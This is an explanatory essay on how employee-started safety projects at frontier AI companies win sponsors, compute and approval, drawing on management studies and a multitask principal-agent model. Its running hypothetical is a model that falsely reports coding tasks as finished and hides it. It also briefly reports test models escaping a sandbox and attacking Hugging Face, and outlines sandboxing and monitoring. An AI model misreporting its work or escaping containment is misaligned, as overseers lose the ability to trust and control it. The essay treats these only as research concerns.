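# How employee-started safety projects inside AI companies are sponsored, resourced and governed

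## What an internal safety project is and who decides about it

The companies that train the most capable AI models employ researchers to find out how those models could cause harm and to prevent it. Managers set much of the agenda, but some of the work starts with an employee who has an idea and tries it out. An employee's idea eventually needs resources that someone else controls if it is to develop further.

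Suppose a researcher suspects that her company's model reports coding tasks as finished when it has given up on them. Over a few evenings she writes a test, runs it on a small model that any employee may use, and sees the behaviour often enough to worry. She wants to know whether the next model, still in training, does the same thing and hides it better. To find out, she needs someone else to approve several weeks' use of a block of chips, the help of two colleagues who know the training code, and access to the new model, which few employees may use.

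Her employer is a *frontier developer*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. She is doing *safety work*, which covers research, testing and tools meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or acting against their developers' intentions. The study is also an *internal project*, because she proposed it herself and it was not assigned by leadership. To continue, she needs a *sponsor*, a manager or executive who gives the project resources and defends it when the company sets priorities. The chips fall under *compute*, meaning time on the specialised processors that train and run AI models, which is usually the scarcest resource in a frontier developer. To hire for the project instead of borrowing people, her team needs *headcount*, the number of staff positions a team may fill.

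### Four kinds of safety work

Her evening test is an unofficial side project, so nobody had to approve it and nobody has to defend it. OpenAI became less welcoming to unofficial work during 2026. Fidji Simo, then head of the applications business, told staff in March that the company would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). By November Sam Altman, the chief executive, was also urging employees to drop "side quests", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, which cites Fortune. The projects OpenAI cut back that year, including the Sora video app and a separate robotics team, were far larger than one person's experiment, and neither article links the phrase to safety research. But researchers who are wondering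 whether to ask for a month of paid time have heard the instruction too.

An approved project has a recognised lead and a claim on compute. At OpenAI, it also appears in a spreadsheet of about 300 projects. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank these projects every one to two months. Approval therefore lasts until the next review, when the lead may have to justify the project again.

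A standing team has its own head, its own positions and a remit that continues after any one study ends. Its members can usually begin small studies within that remit with only the team head's approval. A standing team can still be short-lived. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

Tasks assigned from the top begin with a requirement, and staffing follows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. The ideal form of this documentation is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that the aviation and nuclear power industries use.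 OpenAI then treated full safety cases as an aspiration, but seven weeks later its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced. Once executives adopt a rule like this, someone has to do the work, so no researcher has to persuade a manager to approve it.

One piece of research can pass through several of these forms, and each change gives a different person the power to end it. While the researcher's coding test is a side project, she can drop it whenever she likes. An approved project depends on whoever ranks it, and a standing team lasts until an executive reorganises the company. If the company requires every new model to take her test before employees may use it, the test becomes an assigned task and continues for as long as the requirement is in force, possibly after she has left.

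### Five resources and the people who grant them

| What the project needs | In the researcher's case | Who usually grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Her own working hours and those of two colleagues | Her manager for her hours; the colleagues' managers, or someone above both teams, for theirs |
| Compute | A block of chips for several weeks | The head of research, for anything beyond what her team already holds |
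| Access to models and data | The unreleased model and records of its training | The team that trains the model, together with security staff |
| A place in the production system | Running her test, or a monitor built from it, on models in daily use | The engineers and product managers who run those models |
| Permission to publish | A paper or blog post about the flaw | Research leaders, often with legal and communications staff |

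Compute is the best documented of the five because Chen has described his role in allocating it. Line managers mostly allocate staff time, and outsiders see little of this process.

Access to unreleased models has become harder to get. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's account of its procedures since then describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test models inside sandboxes (closed computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work; and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI limits the model's privileges, runs the work on virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The model the researcher wants is still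 at this stage, the most restricted one. She would have to run her experiment inside the sandbox, and a design that depends on live websites would conflict with the company's stated position that frontier training should happen without live internet access. The precaution is sensible, but it means someone else must now approve her project.

At OpenAI, a safety tool that starts as a study and ends as a monitor on live traffic has to move from research to product, so it needs support from the product side as well as a research sponsor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over the product organisation in April 2026, while research stayed with Chen. When the company broke up its robotics team that November, it divided the staff the same way, with research going to Chen and applied work to Brockman. A new tool could become part of OpenAI's existing monitoring, which the company says now covers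 frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which the model uses tools.

Most of the public evidence about how AI companies decide what research to publish comes from disputes. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to run into trouble over research he wanted to publish. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The episode reveals little about who formally approves papers, but it suggests that the chief executive's opinion can matter even where he has no formal role in the decision.

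No one in the table controls all five resources, so a good sponsor is someone who controls one or two and can get the rest from colleagues of equal rank. A team manager who believes in the study but has no influence with the people training the next model can give the researcher time to work on it but little else.

### From the researcher to the board

At OpenAI, the management chain above safety researchers changed several times in 2026. The Information reported in March that Altman had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced he was leaving. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems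 while the company looked for a permanent one. By August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). According to the statement, the research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all worked under her.

The researcher's request would go to her manager, then to Jain, then to Glaese. Glaese's title and the fact that Chen wrote the memo suggest that it would go to Chen next. How far up a request goes depends on the resources involved. A manager can free up a few afternoons. Borrowing two colleagues from a model-training team probably requires approval from someone with authority over both groups, and a request for a large block of compute goes to Chen and Pachocki.

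Chen has been responsible for both the performance and the safety of models since March 2025, according to heise online's *All about global growth*, a report on that month's reshuffle. The executive who decides how much compute goes to making models more capable therefore also oversees the people who study their risks. Chen defends the arrangement by saying it gives safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics summarised by The Next Web reply that a safety team loses some independence when it answers to research managers, and that it will find it harder to delay or stop a product than a team with a separate reporting line would. Both views can be right for an employee with a new idea. She is closer to the people who have the chips and the unreleased model, but if Chen turns her down, the only executive she can still appeal to is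 Altman, who gave up direct oversight of safety in March.

Altman answers to the board. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all its projects (Fortune, 2024). Altman was a member until that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, may review the company's judgements on whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that the board committee may oversee those judgements.

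In practice these bodies deal with whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release, although "all projects" might seem to include the researcher's. A company of roughly 4,500 people, the figure The Information gave in March 2026, does not send a request for two colleagues to its directors. There are in effect two chains of approval. The one for resources ends with the head of research for most projects, and the one for decisions about models can reach the board. A finding may move up the second chain even if the project behind it never got past a manager on the first. If the coding test shows that the next model conceals its failures, that result belongs in the safety review, regardless of who paid for the chips.

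Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish more about who approves a model than about who approves a study. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, also had a role. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's equivalent document, plans for models that reached a warning level went to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have been more specific about their own place in the company. In an August 2024 Alignment Forum post, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan named the four leaders of their AGI safety team and its executive sponsor, the co-founder Shane Legg. A new employee can learn from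 the post whose support matters, but not how much compute Legg can provide.

### How good the evidence is

Frontier developers publish few budgets for safety work, and outsiders have little power to demand them. Much of the testing also stays inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. That month, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and statutory powers to access models among the gaps in regulation.

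Journalists provide some of the missing information, often from sources they cannot name. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quoted one such source as saying that the departing executives had underperformed and should have gone long before. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeated a Financial Times quote from another, who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Both sources may be honest, but readers cannot tell which of them stood to gain from the story. The Financial Times and OpenAI even disagree about whether the company's Preparedness team still exists.

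Repeated reporting can also be mistaken for confirmation. The Next Web's account of the July reorganisation and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* both rely on a single Wired report. They differ slightly on the source of Chen's much-quoted sentence about integrating safety work, which The Next Web attributes to his note to employees and Engadget to a statement to Wired. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter more if the sentence promised resources, because a promise to staff and a statement to the press carry different weight.

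Claims by former employees are easier to judge when they sign their names, because readers know what post they held. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in the autumn of 2026 after more than three years, wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only once they have emerged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. This is still the view of one person who had decided to leave.

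Little systematic research deals with safety projects inside AI companies. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such posts. They sorted the work into seven occupations, from engineer to policy analyst, and cited earlier studies in which practitioners struggled with misaligned incentives and young organisational cultures. A safety researcher at OpenAI would recognise those difficulties. But the postings came from companies and non-profits across many sectors, the search terms were about ethics, fairness and transparency, and the last interview took place in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Studies like this can show how a specialist without formal power persuades a product manager, but they are much less informative about workplaces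 where the specialist also competes for chips with the team that trains the company's next model.

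## How a researcher's idea gains time and a sponsor

So far the researcher with the coding test has needed only her own free time in the evenings. Before the test becomes a regular part of her company's model checks, she has to produce a result that convinces other people, find a sponsor, win formal approval, get staff and secure a place for the test in the organisation that will last if she loses interest. Projects can take these steps in a different order. For example, Anthropic's research on the welfare of AI models started with a full-time job, and its coding tool Claude Code spread through the company before its public release.

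Management researchers studied how ideas rise through large organisations long before frontier AI developers existed, and their work explains fairly well where employee-started safety projects stall.

### Starting without permission

Innovation researchers call it *bootlegging* when employees pursue an idea for the company's benefit but without formal support, often out of senior managers' sight. The term excludes schemes like Google's, which let staff spend 20% of their time on personal projects, because the company has given permission in advance. The usual explanation for bootlegging is that companies ask for new ideas but provide too few resources to develop them. However, *The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) points to underground work that does not fit this explanation, and its title distinguishes missionary, user and exploratory orientations.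 A researcher who believes the next model will hide its failures probably has a partly missionary orientation.

Bootlegging seems to benefit at least some of the people who do it. In *Going Underground*, Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) studied a multinational they call Neptune, where scientists must account for their time in work plans that managers audit. They interviewed 25 senior technical staff and 10 research managers, then sent an anonymous survey to all 600 senior scientists and engineers. Of the 408 who replied, 238 gave complete enough answers to analyse. The outcome measure was an annual rating by a committee of managers of each person's contribution to new products, processes and technologies. About a quarter of the sample held the top rating.

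Respondents had spent an average of 14% of their working week on unofficial projects three years before the survey. Raising that share to 23%, with other factors held constant, increased the probability of a top rating by 17%. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that bootleggers can explore directions that formal projects rule out and put off judgement until they have evidence. One engineer told them about a product idea that management had dismissed as stupid. The engineer and a colleague made the product by hand, gave it to ten consumers and told management that nine thought it was fantastic.

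The three researchers found that earlier bootlegging predicted the 2010 rating, while the ratings for 2008 and 2009 did not predict bootlegging in 2010. This makes it less likely that top-rated scientists bootleg more simply because they have earned more freedom to do as they like. However, respondents had to remember how they had spent their time three years earlier, and they all worked for one company.

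The benefit also depended on the unit, appearing where there was a strong record of innovation and where colleagues bootlegged too. Partway through the study, Neptune began selecting early-stage ideas more strictly, and people who had increased their unofficial work over that period were less likely to get the top rating. OpenAI's regular project rankings and its executives' warnings against "side quests" look like a similar tightening. If the same pattern holds at OpenAI, a researcher there would do better to disclose her idea fairly early.

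Neptune may be only a limited guide to AI companies. Its scientists had worked there for almost 20 years on average, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, so they had had time to gain allies. Their ratings depended mainly on realised effects such as sales and operating costs, and a test that delays a release would look like a failure by that measure. They could also make a prototype by hand. An AI researcher can do the equivalent only while a small, freely available model is enough. Since the Hugging Face attack, quietly borrowing an unreleased model would be a security breach, even if she meant well.

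Unofficial work on the harms of AI is common too, or at least it was in 2019. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations who worked on *responsible AI*, which here meant mainly the fairness and accountability of machine-learning products. Eleven of the 26 did this work outside their official job, and 14 worked without a team. The volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by doing it. A few interviewees described stress. Many projects at this stage probably end without anyone deciding to stop them, because the person doing the work gets tired or has a deadline in her official job.

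### Turning a result into a case

In several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, a full-time responsible-AI team formed only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment. This is the closest published match to the path the researcher hopes to follow. The volunteers had something specific to show about a model while the company could still act. One interviewee took screenshots of troubling outputs and sent them to the colleagues whose support mattered. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

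Most interviewees had no measure of what their work achieved. Product teams counted clicks, new users and revenue, none of which goes up when a harm is prevented. Some practitioners therefore argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. The researcher's test may also find nothing, which would be good news about the model but would make it hard for her to ask for more time.

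Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford proposed a theory of this kind of persuasion in a 1993 article on *issue selling*. Senior managers can attend to only a few matters at once, so what an organisation acts on depends partly on which issues people lower down raise and how they raise them. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues tested parts of this theory in *Reading the wind* (1997) by asking middle managers what they consider before taking an issue to the top. The managers most often cited top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a good moment. Some concerns must therefore never reach an executive, because the person who noticed the problem expects the people above her not to listen.

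In *Moves that matter*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2001) collected 82 accounts of attempts to sell an issue and identified packaging, involvement and timing as important moves. Packaging is the researcher's choice to present her finding as a sign of deception in a powerful model or as a defect in a product that customers pay for. Involvement could mean asking an engineer from the training team to help design the test, so that the team does not first hear of the finding as a criticism. The best time is probably before the model's next safety review. In the last week before a launch, everyone she needs will be busy and acting on the finding will be most disruptive.

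The accounts came from 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. They are useful for showing what experienced managers believe works, but managers recalling their own campaigns may credit a clever pitch for a decision that executives would have made anyway.

### What a sponsor has to do

Burgelman (1983) argued that large firms need both the variety that comes from employees acting on their own initiative and the order that comes from a common strategy. He had followed six new ventures inside one large American high-technology firm and interviewed 61 of the people involved. The ideas usually came from staff close to the technology. They had to define the venture by showing what it was and that it could work, and then give it impetus by winning the resources to make it grow. Meanwhile, top management shaped everyone's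 choices through budgets, reporting lines and rewards.

New ventures often fell outside the official strategy, because the strategy described the firm's existing business. Middle managers supported a venture while it was small, worked out what larger purpose it could serve and tried to persuade top management to widen the strategy to include it. When they succeeded, the new strategy justified work that employees had already begun.

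A manager who tells the researcher to carry on has therefore done only the easier part of the job. Someone also has to explain to the executives who rank projects why hidden failures in coding tasks belong near the top of the list. Whether the sponsor stays also matters. A researcher at OpenAI who had spent the spring of 2026 persuading Johannes Heidecke would have had to start again in July, when Heidecke announced his departure.

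Expensive projects may need senior support from the start. The preliminary results of *Raising Radicals*, a study of Fortune 1000 firms, link champions in top management to ventures that are costly and visible and that take the firm in a new direction. This qualifies the view that the most innovative ventures have champions low in the organization. Some senior people are both a project's advocate and its sponsor. Shane Legg, the executive sponsor of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, seems to be one of them.

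Finding either kind of sponsor is easier for people who are already well connected. Practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues relied on personal relationships to get things done, and several said their seniority got their concerns heard. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems but could not get managers and the team to talk to each other properly. "People weren't open for scrutinization," the data scientist said. A junior researcher with a good result but no network may have no more success in a company like that.

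### From approval to a permanent place

Once a sponsor has agreed, the project still has to fit into the organisation. When one interviewee raised algorithmic fairness, the response was "Whose job is this?" An idea outside every team's remit is easy to turn down without disputing its value. Research and product teams also found it hard to justify responsible-AI work when other projects better matched the company's existing incentives. Approval will also depend on the researcher's request for compute.

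A researcher who starts a project can lose control of it when the company staffs it. Of the 15 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed who held official responsible-AI posts, eight had come from outside the organisation. The other seven had moved from different roles inside it, four of them from project management and only two from research. An employee who proves that a job needs doing may therefore see someone else get it. This may be good for the project, since running a team takes different skills from designing a test, but it is a poor reward for an employee who spent her evenings on the work.

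The interviewees also described what helped. Most of those with official posts valued the freedom to shape their own roles. Others mentioned internal review boards, a recognised way to escalate problems to management, publication rules that people followed, and product teams that handled responsibility for AI harms as part of their normal workflow. Some organisations rewarded employees for educating colleagues or for taking risks in the public interest. These arrangements move some of the burden from the person who cares most to the organisation, but few of the organisations had them in 2019. Most interviewees hoped that companies would eventually require a responsible-AI review before releasing any new feature.

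Such a requirement may protect the work better than a separate department would. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing the Internal Corporate Venturing Process* describes research by Norman Fast on firms that had set up separate divisions for new ventures. Many were short-lived, and most of the rest changed drastically when the firm's strategy shifted or the division lost political standing. To drop a required test, executives must at least change a rule, and they might have to explain why.

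### How model welfare research began at Anthropic

For few safety projects inside frontier developers have the people involved described in detail how the work began. One exception is Anthropic's research on *model welfare*, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that deserve moral consideration. It is only partly safety work in the usual sense, because it concerns harm to models as well as harm by them, but Anthropic presents it as part of responsible development and it draws on the same staff.

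The exploratory phase of Anthropic's AI welfare work took place outside the company, not as an employee's side project. Kyle Fish had co-founded Eleos AI, a research organisation concerned with AI sentience and wellbeing, and had worked on an independent report arguing that companies should take the subject seriously. Anthropic had funded early research that led to the report. In September 2024 the company hired Fish to work full-time on AI welfare within its alignment science team, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. Fish therefore had a salary and a team before he had any results from inside the company.

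Transformer does not name the manager who created the post, but Fish evidently had sympathisers. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, had co-written papers relevant to AI welfare. One of the alignment leads had written that AI companies should do preparatory work for welfare commitments, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had said in 2023 that AI consciousness might soon become an issue. Fish said at the time that Anthropic had no organisational view on AI welfare, but the company was prepared to pay one person to look into it, which kept the cost of backing an uncertain idea low.

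The first result that many outsiders noticed came about by accident. Fish had set up experiments in which copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, talked to each other with as little steering as possible, and had built a way to sort the conversations by topic and mood. Almost all of them turned to consciousness and philosophy, then to long exchanges of gratitude, and finally to something like meditative silence. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, found the same pattern in separate experiments meant to provoke surprising behaviour. In *Claude Finds God*, a joint interview with Fish, Bowman said it was still not obvious how important the phenomenon was. Both thought that a mild tendency towards warmth might grow stronger as two models echoed each other. The pattern was weak evidence about consciousness, but it appeared in the published model card and people talked about it.

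Fish also led a pilot welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 before its launch, which connected the research to the company's release process. Anthropic announced a model welfare programme and said it overlapped with existing work on alignment, safeguards, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and Claude's character. That overlap gives other teams some reason to want the programme to continue.

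One idea from this work reached users when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the ability to end some conversations. Fish and his colleagues first tested this with simulated users, then monitored how the model used it in practice. Claude mostly ended conversations in which people kept abusing it, sending repetitive messages or asking for harmful content after it had refused. Fish told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that his team was focusing on "very low-cost interventions" that hardly reduce the models' value to users. He also argued that many welfare measures help safety, for instance by building trust with systems that may become more powerful than people.

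This is good packaging in the terms of the issue-selling research, and Fish may well be right on the merits. It also shows how little the programme's early measures, such as saving the files of old models and letting Claude leave an abusive conversation, burdened Anthropic. The early history offers no evidence on whether the programme's supporters would defend a measure that delayed a release or made Claude noticeably less useful.

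### Claude Code and the advantage of willing users

Claude Code gained support more easily. Boris Cherny built it as a side project in an experimental division of Anthropic that he compares to Bell Labs, the telephone-company laboratory, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Cherny returned to the office to find colleagues already using the prototype in their daily work, according to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*. It spread from team to team over the following months, and Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. Amodei was so surprised by its popularity that he asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

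Amodei could see employees choosing the tool, so Cherny did not have to persuade him that the problem was real. The engineers who liked the tool were also the ones whose time and support it needed. A safety project rarely has this advantage, because the people it protects are mostly outside the company and many will never know that it helped them.

Claude Code had other advantages besides demand. Cherny worked in a division set up for experiments, so he had less need to hide his work, and the tool suited the company's business. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic saw itself as an enterprise AI company and had planned to build strong coding abilities first, testing products with technical customers before offering them more widely. But he said this in January 2026, when Claude Code was already known to be a success. The ventures Burgelman studied also looked like part of the company's plan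 after top management had revised it to include them. Visible demand very probably made sponsorship easier, but comparing two projects at one company cannot separate its effect from that of the prospect of revenue or the freedom Cherny had in his job.

Some safety tools can attract users in the same way. Engineers may start running the researcher's test without being told to if it helps them find the faults that customers complain about, and she can then take the usage figures to her next meeting. A monitor that slows the model down or blocks legitimate requests is harder to get into production, because the colleagues who must install it also have to deal with the delays and blocked requests.

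### The projects nobody hears about

All these stories are subject to *survivorship bias*, which means judging a method only by the cases that succeeded. Claude Code and model welfare research are publicly known because they lasted, whereas researchers seldom write publicly about experiments they dropped. Many Anthropic employees may have built a tool they liked, shown it to colleagues and got nowhere. Without knowing how many, nobody can say whether Cherny's approach usually works or whether he was lucky.

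The management studies have the same problem to varying degrees. Criscuolo and colleagues criticise earlier research for looking only at bootleg projects, and they avoid this in their own survey by including scientists who did little or no unofficial work. Burgelman studied ventures that were still under way, which limits hindsight, but all six were already major projects. Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees largely through recommendations from other practitioners, among people still active in the field in late 2019, so they were unlikely to reach anyone who had already given up. Some interviewees left their organisations before the paper was finished in October 2020.

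Company records would help only in part. OpenAI's spreadsheet of projects could show which approved studies lost their place at a later ranking, but it does not include experiments that employees run in the evening. Employees may also prefer not to record such work. At Neptune, interviewees were reluctant to report their bootlegging in a company-supported survey because they feared punishment from senior managers, so the researchers made the survey anonymous.

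## Where the interests of researchers and the company part

Neptune's scientists and managers could both want good products and still disagree about how the scientists should spend their time, especially when the managers saw only some of the results. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act on its behalf but cannot observe everything the agent does.

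In the simplest principal-agent models, the agent has one task and chooses only how hard to work. A researcher at a frontier AI developer can work on making a model more capable or on finding out whether it is safe, so how she divides her time also matters.

### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrated the problem with a dispute about teachers' pay. Supporters of linking pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. The same worry applies to any job in which one task is easier to measure than another, because a bonus for the measurable task can draw attention away from the rest.

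Managers at an AI company can measure capability work more easily than safety work. They can quickly see when a change to training raises a benchmark score. But if a researcher tests a model for deception in coding tasks and finds none, the model may be honest or the test may be too weak to detect it.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to give each task, and the company pays her a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. As long as she does some of both tasks, the reward rates that make her and the company jointly best off are:

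β = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹B

Holmstrom and Milgrom write α where this version has β. The symbols mean the following:

- β is the list of reward rates, one for each task: the extra pay for one more unit of measured performance.
- B is the list of what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the company.
- r is the worker's risk aversion, or how much she dislikes pay that varies with luck.
- C is a table of how her personal cost of effort rises. The entries on its diagonal show how much harder each task becomes as she does more of it. The other entries show how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of doing more of the other.
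- Σ is a table of measurement error, with the variance for each task on its diagonal.
- I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables, and ⁻¹ stands for the matrix equivalent of division.

Suppose that capability and safety effort are equally valuable, so B = (1, 1). Let C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and r = 1. The variance is 0.5 for the capability task and unbounded for the safety task, which means nobody can measure safety performance. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

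A reward for safety would then depend only on chance, so its best rate is zero. Inverting C shows that each extra unit of β₁, the reward for capability, produces 4/3 of a unit more capability effort and 2/3 of a unit less safety effort, for a net gain to the company of 2/3. The extra effort costs the worker 4/3 × β₁, and the extra risk costs her 1/2 × β₁. The gain equals the total cost when 2/3 = 11/6 × β₁, which gives a best reward of about 0.36. If safety had no value to the company, the gain would be 4/3 and the best reward would be about 0.73.

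Changing one or two of the assumptions gives quite different answers:

| Assumptions | Best reward for capability |
|---|---|
| Safety has no value to the company | 0.73 |
| Safety is as valuable as capability and equally easy to measure | 0.57, with the same reward for safety |
| Safety is as valuable as capability, but nobody can measure it | 0.36 |
| Safety is twice as valuable as capability, but nobody can measure it | 0 |
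| Nobody can measure safety, but work on either task makes the other easier (−0.5 replaces 0.5 in C) | 1.09 |

In the last case, a bonus for capability work also encourages safety work, so the company has no reason to keep the bonus low. The conflict is greatest when safety work takes time away from capability work and does nothing to advance it.

### Weaker bonuses or separate jobs

The example favours weak bonuses for capability work when the same person is responsible for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom go further, showing that a fixed wage with no bonus is best when a worker has one pool of attention to divide and the whole job is worthless without a task that isn't measured. This holds even if the worker does not mind risk. They use the result to explain why homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing a remodel on time, since the builder might hurry and neglect the details.

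The other remedy is to split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a company dividing many small tasks between two identical workers does best to make one person responsible for each task, and to give one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The company can then tie the second worker's pay closely to her results, because she has no hard-to-measure work, such as safety, to neglect. This is an argument for a central team of safety researchers whose pay does not depend on product results.

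Separating safety and capability jobs works less well when safety researchers need help from capability staff. The researcher with the coding test needs two colleagues who know the training code, and a strong bonus for capability work gives them a reason to refuse. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that a company may be unable to separate some tasks, because a worker can always sacrifice quality for speed.

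Other assumptions of the economic model may also fail in an AI laboratory. It suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but a safety study may not show its value until a more dangerous AI model arrives. It also treats effort as the scarce input, but the researcher is eager to do the work and lacks compute, which cutting her colleagues' bonuses would not provide.

The most serious problem is that B measures value to the company, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it or cares about it. A company that ignored such harm could follow the formula exactly and still reward capability as if safety had no value.

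Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems realistic for safety researchers. They point out that an employer can encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it, and they expect the tightest restrictions where performance in the main job is hard to measure. By that logic, a company that pays its safety researchers a fixed salary would also be strict about side projects. But the outside activities in their model benefit only the worker. The coding test may also benefit the company, so banning "side quests" could hurt it more than the model suggests.

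### Formal and real authority

A researcher often knows more than any executive about which safety study is worth doing, and this gives her some power. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior can keep formal authority but lose much of the real authority to a better-informed subordinate.

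In their model, the superior and the subordinate can each put effort into investigating possible projects. Some projects are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. If the superior finds out which project she prefers, she chooses it, whatever the subordinate wants. If only the subordinate knows, the superior follows the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough for her to expect a benefit. If neither knows, they do nothing.

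Closer supervision gives the superior more control but discourages the researcher's initiative. Suppose the superior has a 20% chance of being well informed and the researcher a 60% chance. The researcher's proposal then decides the outcome 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). If the superior looks into projects more closely and raises her own chance to 40%, the researcher's share falls to at most 36% (0.6 × 0.6), and probably lower, because a researcher who expects to be overruled has less reason to prepare a good proposal.

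Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or must decide quickly. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki have about 300 projects to rank every one to two months. Spending an hour on each would take seven and a half 40-hour weeks, which is nearly all of a two-month interval. For most of the small projects, they almost certainly rely on what project leads and managers tell them. A large request deserves a closer look, so a researcher who asks for several weeks of compute is more likely to be overruled than one who asks for a few afternoons.

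If executives think a researcher wants to slow down releases whatever her tests show, they have reason to check her proposals more carefully or reject them without reading them. A record of honestly reporting when her tests find no danger could therefore help her win approval later.

### The pressures on the company

Release dates come up repeatedly in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of people trying to bring ethics into product development. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. They also observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

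Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle. But product managers controlled the time and resources, and company leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model, by which point any major change would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

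Performance measures made this worse. A doctoral student had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more money than restricting it, and he saw none during his internship. He also had three bosses in three months, so he could not easily learn what others had already tried. Another interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem around a launch and had no protection if he reported it. Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals bear risks that the organisation should bear.

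Their sample has gaps. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Only four of the 25 participants worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One director from outside responsible AI said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that small teams could not audit every product. He has a point about scale, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias.

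The literature review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) covers 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers searched computer-science databases, journals in other fields and the citations of papers they had already found. Two of them annotated each study's methods and findings, and the whole team helped group the results into themes. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only two used controlled experiments.

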